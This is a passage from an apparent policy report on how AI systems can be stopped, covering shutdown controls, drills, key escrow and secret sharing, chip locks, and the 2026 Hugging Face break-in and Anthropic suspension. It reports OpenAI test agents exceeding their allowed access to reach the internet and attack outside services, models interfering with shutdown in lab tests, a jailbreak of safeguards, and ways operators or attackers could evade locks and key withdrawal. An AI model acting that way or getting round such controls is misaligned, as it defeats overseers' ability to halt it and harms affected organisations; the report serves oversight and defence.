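- The retailer can disconnect the refund tool. The agents can still email customers and promise them refunds.
- The cloud company can shut down the server that runs the agents' program. Cloud software often restarts failed programs automatically, so the agents may reappear on another server.
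- Whoever runs the network can block the agents' connections. A block on forbidden routes isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the software store, which they were allowed to use.
- The data centre can cut the electricity. That halts only the machines in the building, possibly along with other customers' work, and it may destroy the logs that would explain the fault.

None of these measures gets back money that has already gone.

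Two controls are much better than one, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose that stopping the model leaves 10% of the agents' pending actions running, and that revoking credentials also leaves 10%. If the failures were unrelated, using both controls would leave only 1%. But if engineers used the same out-of-date list for both, both might miss the same server, leaving nearly 10% of the actions running. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the events of July, and in its technical report it calls for the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack to be independent of one another.

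Stopping a system may require several companies to act together, and they need to agree on how before an emergency. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have left. The retailer could avoid this problem by making the duty to act part of its contracts with the developer, the cloud company and the payment company. The contracts should also include a phone number that is answered at night.

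A shutdown control has to work without the agent's cooperation. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Even without deliberate interference, telling an agent to stop is unreliable. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether an outsider could halt a misbehaving web-browsing agent by putting a message where the agent would read it. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful tasks and 250 harmless ones. The messages sometimes worked, but success depended heavily on which model the agent used, and every message also stopped agents doing legitimate work. These are best-case results, because the researchers made sure that the agents saw the message. Such a message might still help a website with no other defence, but an operator can do much better by revoking the agent's passwords.

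The stop controls need protection too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An AI operator should keep its stop controls on a separate system that the agents cannot reach, and should check who is sending each order, because anyone able to forge one could turn off a hospital's software.

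### Published weights cannot be recalled

No measure on the ladder affects the copies of an open-weight model that other people run. The developer can take down its download page and close its hosted service, but those copies keep working.

Hugging Face benefited from this in July. After the commercial models refused to analyse the attack, its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The developer of GLM-5.2 had no control over that work, and would have had none over an attacker running the same model.

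After a model's weights are published, other people can still act against whoever runs a harmful copy. A cloud company can close the customer's account, and a victim can block the connection. Websites that distribute models can remove the file to slow its spread, although Perez found nothing directed at these websites in the laws and standards he surveyed. The holder's last chance to keep control of every copy is therefore before publication. If a model's release requires the holder's agreement, publishing its weights should require a separate agreement.

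### Who stopped the July 2026 break-in

Several people had a chance to stop OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board around late May. In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

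OpenAI stopped part of the system on 5 July, after finding that the agents had taken control of the software store they had crashed the night before. The company carefully took the store offline, preserving the evidence in its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. But the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, when its monitoring software, which uses language models to pick out serious alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the security holes, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines without knowing who was attacking them or which model was involved. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July.

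OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference, says OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's technical report dates the discovery to 20 July, after that contact and further investigation, and says the company concluded only that the activity was "likely related" to the attack. OpenAI then told Hugging Face, began containing the agents, and announced the incident the next day.

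Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore stopped the attack at least four days before the operator began to contain the source. But Hugging Face could protect only itself, and the agents had also attacked one other outside service.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model used only inside the company. Closing customers' accounts would not have affected that model. An operator needs the same escalating measures for its internal tests, and the people authorized to use them have to see the alerts.

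### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In Perez's incident study, nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez excluded another 187 incidents because AI was only incidental to them.

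Perez counted a stop only if somebody or something interrupted the system before the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the collision was already over.

Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations stopped systems in 76 cases, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms and cloud companies cut systems off in the remaining 34.

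Of the 972 cases without a stop, 340 resembled the first accident at Davis station, in that somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. What was missing varied greatly with the kind of harm and the kind of system:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Mainly lacked authority | Mainly lacked technical capacity |
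|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 20% | 80% |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 14% | 86% |

The high figures for missing authority depend heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the material. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases they attributed to missing authority. If the main obstacle is instead the difficulty of detecting such material, all 249 could move to the other category, and the overall share lacking authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez tested a smaller change, affecting 78 cases, which lowered the share to 68%.

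The findings on physical harm and agents are less affected by that rule, but they rest on only 64 and 35 incidents, respectively. The language models' classifications are also imperfect. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classifications in five.

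The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop controls, because the database collects things that went wrong and probably omits cases where an engineer halted a faulty system before it hurt anyone. Perez also found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. That is some reason to focus mostly on ordinary failures, such as missing controls and unused stop buttons, but his data end in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

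### Stopping in the right order

A sudden stop can itself cause damage. In a chemical plant, the running process may keep heat and pressure under control, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. Perez points out that standards for machinery distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

If somebody stops an agent while it is moving a customer's credit between two accounts, it may have emptied the first without yet filling the second. For the retailer's agents, a controlled stop might go like this:

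1. Stop new work from arriving, and prevent any agent from starting another.
2. Disable the tools that pay, delete or publish, and hold everything in their queues.
3. Allow two minutes for the agents' program to finish or reverse any half-made change to a database.
4. Save the agents' unfinished work and the last of the logs where the agents cannot alter them.
5. Stop the model and revoke the credentials.
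6. Ask the payment company and the email provider whether anything is still arriving.

The order of shutdown steps may depend on the danger. If an agent is copying the model weights to an outside machine, the operator should cut the network first, even if this damages some records. If the operator continuously copies the logs to separate storage, an abrupt stop will lose only a few seconds of evidence.

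A stop is also more useful if the agents' actions don't become final immediately. Perez suggests requiring a delay for certain actions, such as holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the retailer held every refund for 30 minutes, and the operator noticed the fault and froze the queue within that time, no money would leave. Customers would hardly notice the delay, but the same delay could be dangerous for an emergency service.

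### Fallbacks for the people who depend on a system

When an operator obeys a stop order, a hospital that uses the model may lose it despite having done nothing wrong. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as treating the most urgent patients first, authorising payments or supplying water. He found no such duty in existing law.

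A minimum service is much easier to prepare for than a normal one. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 600 scans a day by urgency, and its staff can sort 200 by hand. It could plan to sort only the emergency department's scans if the model is stopped, and let the routine ones wait. The staff would need to practise, because people who haven't sorted a scan in two years will be slow at first.

A backup supplier helps only if it doesn't depend on the same model. Two software companies may both resell one developer's model, so an order to stop that model would disable both companies' products. A supplier that could easily take on one extra hospital may fail if 50 switch to it on the same day.

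The fallback has to cover damage that remains after the agent stops. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. Perez also recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and regularly testing that they can be restored. The regulator needs a fallback too, because a stop it orders might also shut down the software it is using to manage the emergency.

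### Suspension and deletion

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish an off-switch, which suspends a system and stores its weights and state, from a kill switch, which destroys it. They ask whether future AI systems with legal rights could still be subject to a compulsory stop, and they compare suspension to quarantine. The distinction also matters in practice, whether or not AI systems should have rights.

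An operator that suspended the wrong system can restart it, and investigators can test a suspended model to find out what went wrong. Both need the system's saved state as well as the weights. This state includes the agents' memory and their lists of unfinished tasks. Without it, a restarted agent might not know which customers had already received a refund and could pay them twice. But the saved state may also contain the cause of the fault, such as a malicious instruction that an agent picked up from an email, so the operator should examine a copy before loading it again.

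When a developer deletes a model, an outsider can't easily confirm that no copies remain. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with its users' facial data. Perez notes that such orders rely on the company's own sworn statement that it has complied. An official who orders deletion during an emergency may destroy the copy that investigators need while others survive elsewhere. It is usually better to suspend the system, secure the weights and decide about deletion after the investigation.

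### Running a drill

An operator can check whether its controls work by running a drill on a test copy of the system, with fictitious customers and accounts. The holder of the shutdown power orders the system stopped without warning, and someone independent of the operator's engineers records three measurements.

The time to halt runs from the holder's order to the agents' last effect on the outside world. Suppose the holder gives the order at 10:00. The engineer on duty confirms that it is genuine by 10:04 and stops the model at 10:06. The operator's screen shows no active agents at 10:07, but the test payment system keeps receiving refunds from a queue until 10:21. The time to halt is therefore 21 minutes, and the operator has missed the 15-minute limit in the retailer's schedule.

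The second measure is the share of processes still running when the time limit expires. If the agents had 1,000 processes at 10:00 and 30 are still active at 10:15, the share is 3%. The operator should also list what those 30 do, since a process that pays refunds matters much more than one that writes logs. The count has to use evidence from outside the operator's inventory, such as cloud bills and the payment system's records. Otherwise a forgotten server would keep running without being counted, and the measured share would be too low.

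The time to restore should include clearing the backlog. The retailer's agents answer about 20,000 emails a day, so a six-hour stop leaves 5,000 unanswered. If the agents can work 25% faster than normal after the restart, they need another 24 hours to catch up. The hospital or retailer should run its fallback during the same drill, because the fallback may have to last much longer than the stop.

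One successful drill is weak evidence that a shutdown control is reliable. A control that fails one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of passing twenty drills in a row. The operator should repeat the drill after any major change to the agents, their tools or their cloud accounts, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

Some drills should begin with an ambiguous alert instead of an order to stop, so that they test whether responders decide to stop the system themselves. People often hesitate to use a stop that works. Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation research which found that pilots abandon an unstable landing approach only about 3% of the time, even though the rules require it. OpenAI's responders faced a similar decision on 27 June and advised letting the test continue.

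## Escrow, shared keys and locks on chips

An outside party that can only give orders depends on people like OpenAI's responders to carry them out. It depends on them much less if it holds something the system needs, such as a decryption key, a password or a permission that expires.

### What a third party can hold in escrow

Escrow means leaving something valuable with a third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions. Software customers sometimes have a supplier's source code held this way in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

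An AI developer could put a copy of its model weights in escrow. This would preserve evidence for investigators, but it wouldn't stop the developer from using the model, because the developer would still have its own copies. Restraining the developer would require encrypting every copy it keeps and giving the escrow holder the only decryption key.

Even then, withdrawing the key doesn't halt a model that is already running. A server needs the key only when it starts, to decrypt the model file and load the weights into its processors' memory. It then answers requests from memory and needs neither the file nor the key until it restarts. If a developer has 1,000 servers and restarts a random 2% of them each day for maintenance, about 545 will still be running 30 days after the holder withdraws the key. A developer that wanted to keep the model running could postpone the maintenance or save an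 unencrypted copy of the weights from a server's memory.

Some processors have a protected mode designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading the memory. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, this mode does not yet cover work spread across several processors, and frontier models need many. Escrowing the weights is therefore a reasonable way to control where new copies start, but a poor way to stop a model in an emergency.

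Escrow of credentials can work within minutes. The retailer's operator could give the holder a password to the cloud account where the 200 agents run, and the holder could switch off the servers without anyone's help. The password should only allow the holder to stop servers, in case it is stolen. The holder needs to test it regularly, because a routine password change could make it useless without anyone noticing. The password also opens only one account, so the holder couldn't use it to stop the agents if the operator moved them to another cloud company.

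When a permission expires regularly, whoever controls its renewal can stop the system by not renewing it. The retailer's hourly credentials for the refund system are a small example. The proposed locks on processors would work the same way, except that an expired permission would halt the model as well as its tools.

### Splitting a key between holders

A single holder can lose a key, misuse it or be unreachable when somebody needs it. Splitting the key into pieces among several people prevents any one of them from misusing it, but losing a single piece makes the key unusable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, called secret sharing, in which any group of holders of a chosen size can recover the key and a smaller group learns nothing about it.

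The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Say the secret is 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. f(1) is 10, while f(2) is 13 and f(3) is 16, which wrap round to 2 and 5. The three holders receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

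Any two holders can find the secret, which is the value of the line at x = 0. Between the first two shares the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders also find a slope of 3, and going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders find a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they get the same slope and secret.

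One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. With only (1, 10), a secret of 0 would fit a slope of 10, a secret of 1 a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since the slope was random, all eleven remain equally likely. Real keys use enormous numbers in place of 11, and a scheme that needs three holders uses a curve in place of a line.

The method doesn't protect against a holder who lies. If the second holder reports 3 instead of 2, the first two shares give a secret of 6, and the first holder can't tell that it is wrong. Checking against the third share would reveal that one of the shares was wrong, but not which one.

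When a key is split into shares, whoever combines them ends up with the whole key and can use it alone next time. Holders who expect to use their power repeatedly therefore need a threshold signature. Each holder uses its own share to compute part of a digital signature, and nobody ever assembles the key.

### How many of five holders should have to agree

In threshold control, any k of n holders must act together, and the hard part is choosing k. Suppose five holders decide independently. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time and agreeing when a stop is needed, and a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a stop when it isn't.

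| Holders who must agree to stop | Chance that a needed stop succeeds | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.23 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.023 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.00003 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.59 | 0.0000003 |

Requiring all five holders almost eliminates wrongful stops, but it fails in about four emergencies out of ten. A majority isn't always the best compromise. If a stop costs $200 million and a disaster $20 billion, as before, and there are ten false alarms for every real danger, missed and needless stops would lose about $172 million on average when three holders are required, $54 million when two are, and $453 million when only one is. Requiring three is better than requiring two only when there are more than about 37 false alarms for each real danger.

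As with the shared power to pause, these figures assume that the holders' errors are independent. If the five always judged alike, k would make no difference, and a needed stop would succeed with probability 0.9 and a wrongful one would happen with probability 0.05. Even a little shared error can make a wrongful stop much more likely. Suppose that in 2% of false alarms a forged report convinces all five holders, while each holder's overall error rate stays at 5%. The chance of a wrongful stop then rises from about 0.1% to 2% under the three-of-five rule, and from about three in ten million to 2% under the five-of-five rule.

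Shared failures can also block needed stops. If a telephone outage cuts off all five holders in 5% of emergencies, the one-of-five rule can succeed at most 95% of the time. A sixth holder on the same telephone network wouldn't raise that limit. It makes more sense to give the existing five different ways to communicate and different sources of evidence.

### What happens when nobody answers

A system's shutdown rule can require three of five key holders to agree either to stop it or to keep it running. Any three holders can stop the system under both rules. But if a storm knocks out three holders' phones, the first rule leaves the system running with nobody able to stop it, while the second stops it even though nobody objected.

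A permission that expires follows the second rule, so the system can stop by accident when holders fail to sign on time. Suppose three of five holders must sign each week to renew the permission, and each independently signs on time with probability 0.9. Renewal will fail in about 0.9% of weeks, which gives a 36% chance of at least one accidental stop over a year.

The holders could instead renew the permission every week but make each renewal last two weeks. The system would then stop by accident only if they missed two renewals in a row, and the yearly chance of that would fall to about 0.4%, if one week's failure doesn't make the next more likely. But the system could also keep running for up to two weeks after the holders decided to stop it. A permission this long is a backstop against operators who disobey, and the holders would still need a faster way to deal with sudden faults, since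 Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best precedent for a lock whose key is held by an outside party is the permissive action link, a device inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and in some places there was little more than an American sentry to stop an allied pilot from using one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons there. Forces in the field kept the weapons ready, while higher American authorities held the codes. Later versions of the device disabled the weapon after several wrong codes were entered.

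The military had reason to dislike the locks, because a missing code could block a launch the president had ordered. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles for decades because a submarine might lose contact with its commanders just when it had to fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denies ever using that code. If Blair was right, the locks were in place but restrained nobody, which is a good reason to have an outsider set and test the codes.

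A permissive action link has the same limit as an encrypted file of weights. It controls whether somebody can arm the weapon, but it can't stop a missile already in flight.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for locks that require AI processors to have permission to run. A nuclear weapon sits unused almost all the time, so keeping it locked doesn't disrupt anything on an ordinary day. AI processors work around the clock and would need fresh permission hundreds of times over their lives, and each missed renewal would cost their owners money. There are also far more of them than there ever were nuclear weapons, and most belong to private companies.

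### How a lock on a chip would work

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) brought chip locks to wide attention. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, the paper suggested adding a small extra processor to each AI chip to hold a digital certificate, which a regulator would periodically renew or could revoke. Ansari quotes the paper as calling remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

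Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, has since worked out a design at the level of circuits. He starts from the observation that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. He therefore wants chips that stop by default. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control something the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. The cycle goes like this:

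1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the part of the chip it controls doesn't work.
2. Each block generates a long random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes these numbers to the authoriser, who holds the reserved power.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a private key. The signed number is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
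5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block switches off its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the next random number will be different. Taking the chip apart doesn't help much either, since the public key can check licences but can't create them. Petrie estimates that a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

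However, ten thousand copies of one design can all have the same flaw, just as five holders can all believe the same forged report. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari worries that 40,000 transistors may be too few once engineers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

The design's allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a chip that has been idle keeps its allowance and could run after the authoriser expected it to stop. The licence also covers the whole chip, so withholding it would halt a hospital's work along with a dangerous agent's. Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future research and doesn't try to settle who should make the decisions.

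How strong the lock has to be depends on who is trying to break it. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with companies that want to avoid a licence fee, because they would mostly attack the software. Well-funded groups could attack the hardware too. A state could rewire individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but rewiring thousands would be too expensive, so he worries more that a state would plant a hidden flaw in the design or at the factory. He would therefore settle for locks that leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find later, instead of requiring unbreakable locks.

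### Slowing a chip down

A chip can be slowed instead of shut off when its permission expires. Ansari describes a proposal called offline licensing, in which an unlicensed processor drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a similar commercial scheme that unlocks extra features on its processors for customers who pay.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that a full shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, and that it disrupts other work on the same chip. They propose restricting the chip's fast internal memory instead. In simulations of Nvidia's A100 processor, cutting one memory store to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while the model was reading a prompt, but made almost no difference while it was writing its answer. Making the same store eight times slower to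 respond mainly reduced performance during writing. An operator or holder could slow either stage, or combine several restrictions.

An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long. Like throttling in general, the mechanism is weak against a single destructive action, and somebody with enough spare chips could make up the lost speed. The researchers also assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the circuits or reach the controls through software, which is a big assumption for a mechanism that so far exists only in a simulator.

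### Weekly signatures from international bodies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed locks on a global scale. He would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm AI does, but if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Buterin (2025), *d/acc*, suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign their approval every week. Consumer devices would be exempt.

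In Petrie's scheme every block needs its own licence, so an authoriser could shut down one owner and spare another. Buterin's signatures would be the same for every device in the world, so the three bodies could not use the lock to punish a particular country or company. This makes the lock harder to abuse, but it also means they could not stop one dangerous model without stopping all the others. Because a stop would be so disruptive, a sensible holder would use the power only in response to an enormous danger.

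Requiring all three signatures makes accidental stops likely. If each body signed on time in 99% of weeks, the chance of at least one accidental worldwide stop in a year would be 79%. At 99.9%, it would still be 14%. If any two of the three could renew, even the 99% bodies would cause an accidental stop in about 1.5% of years. That change would also prevent one body from using the threat of a worldwide stop to extract concessions, though a deliberate stop would then require two bodies to refuse to sign.

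The political difficulty is greater than the mathematical one. American companies and their allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and Ansari expects importing countries to resist a lock that gives a few governments power over their infrastructure. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which proposals for AI treaties often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't switch anything off. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) draws on the project's failed attempt to set up a neutral body for tracing cyberattacks, and concludes that the obstacle was rival states' reluctance to commit, not a lack of ideas. Identical signatures for everyone would remove one reason for states to refuse, but states would still have to let somebody outside their borders turn off their data centres.

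### What exists today

Very little of this exists outside research papers. Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use, and gave low ratings to those most relevant to stopping an AI system.

| Mechanism | State of development |
|---|---|
| Cloud company closes a customer's account | In routine use |
| Signed chip software and protected memory | On sale, designed to protect cloud customers' data |
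| Checking where a chip is | Software exists; no legal duty yet |
| Throttling through a chip's internal memory | Simulated |
| Off-switches embedded in a chip | Designed, no working prototype |
| Several parties' joint control of a training run | Concept only, no prototype |

Nobody has yet settled how to choose the parties to joint control, how to manage their keys, or what to do when one of them doesn't respond.

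Congress has focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, aimed at smuggling to China, would require a way to verify where advanced processors are. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

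Infobae reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the act, wants to go further and will propose a bill next year requiring a licence to operate advanced processors and requiring each processor to verify its licence before connecting. That bill would be much closer to Petrie's design than anything now before Congress.

### New attacks, lost keys and old chips

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, is the best-known opponent of such locks. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that its processors also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The company had a commercial reason to be emphatic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before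 over suspected tracking features in a chip it sold in China.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let the government keep the keys in escrow, divided between two agencies. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the escrow and still encrypt their calls, and few people bought the chip. Clipper is a fair warning about government designs that outsiders haven't tested. But it is a weaker argument against a run licence, because a Clipper key opened private conversations, while a licence key needn't reveal anything about what a chip is doing.

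Nvidia also says that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks partly address this, because breaking any one of them would not free the chip, but they all depend on the authoriser's keys. Somebody who stole those keys could run chips without permission, roughly as people can now. Destroying every copy of the keys would do far more harm, because the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups give thieves more to steal, so it helps to divide each key into shares. If any three of five shares are enough to use the key, it survives the loss of two, and a thief must steal at least three. Petrie also recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by hand.

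Repressive governments, as well as hackers, might misuse the switch. HotHardware mentions that such governments might use it against projects they dislike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a misaligned AI system could use an off switch to shut down other AI systems, and lists who should control such a switch as an open question.

Chips already sold have no security blocks. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Petrie earlier proposed a quicker version that relies on the chips' existing security hardware and new firmware, the basic software built into a device. He considers this version easier to defeat by physical attack, and an owner trying to escape the lock would be unlikely to install it voluntarily.

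Growth in computing power would make locks on new chips more effective. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would provide only 10% of the total after about 33 months and less than 4% after four years. Withholding every licence would then achieve the cut Buterin has in mind. But the old chips together could still run everything they can run today.

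Nvidia has changed its position on tracking, but not on switches. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" while its industry association was calling the requirement potentially infeasible. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Soon afterwards, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A chip that can prove its location already has some of the parts a licence check needs, so Nvidia's objection to a lock now rests more on who might misuse it than on whether it can be built.

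## Ordering and lifting a stop: the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without chip locks or a kill-switch law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, and the company withdrew both models worldwide the same evening. The government lifted its restrictions 18 days later. The case is probably the best available record of how an outside party orders an AI system stopped and then decides when it may restart.

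### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Perez notes that the classifiers diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

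Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

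According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. That is quick for a legal order but slower than the 15 minutes the retailer's schedule allows for a shutdown. It is unclear how much of the time Anthropic spent switching the models off and how much deciding what the letter required.

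### A written order and spoken evidence

The government ordered the suspension in writing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes a letter and gives its time of arrival. Bloomberg later published the letter, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, quotes from it. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka is therefore wrong to claim in *The Off Switch* that Anthropic received only verbal notice and that there was no written order. The mistake may come from Anthropic's complaint that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

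Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. He said he was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain what the models would do for them. The letter gave no end date for the order, and Anthropic's engineers could not have worked out from it what they had to fix.

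Few officials outside the Commerce Department and the White House had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that it had not gone through an interagency review. He explained that this kind of letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping this review makes the procedure fast enough for an emergency, but it also removes the people most likely to notice a badly drafted order.

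### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that customers don't state their nationality when they register, and that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Even a correct location wouldn't establish nationality, since a British engineer and an American one may work in the same San Francisco office.

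Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues more convincingly that the stop would have been much narrower if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. But Anthropic would have had to check the passports of an enormous number of people to prepare for an order that might never come. The check would also have been easy to get around, because the order did not prevent an American from passing Fable's answers to someone abroad.

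Keeping a list of verified organisations is an easier way to prepare for a stop. Mythos 5 already had a small group of known users, and the government later used such a list to restore access for some of them. If the original order had allowed this, hospitals or banks on the list could have kept using the model while Anthropic dealt with the fault.

The order's controls also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that this could shut out researchers needed to repair the fault. The government exempted those employees after two weeks, but only for Mythos. A stop order should exempt a named repair team from the start.

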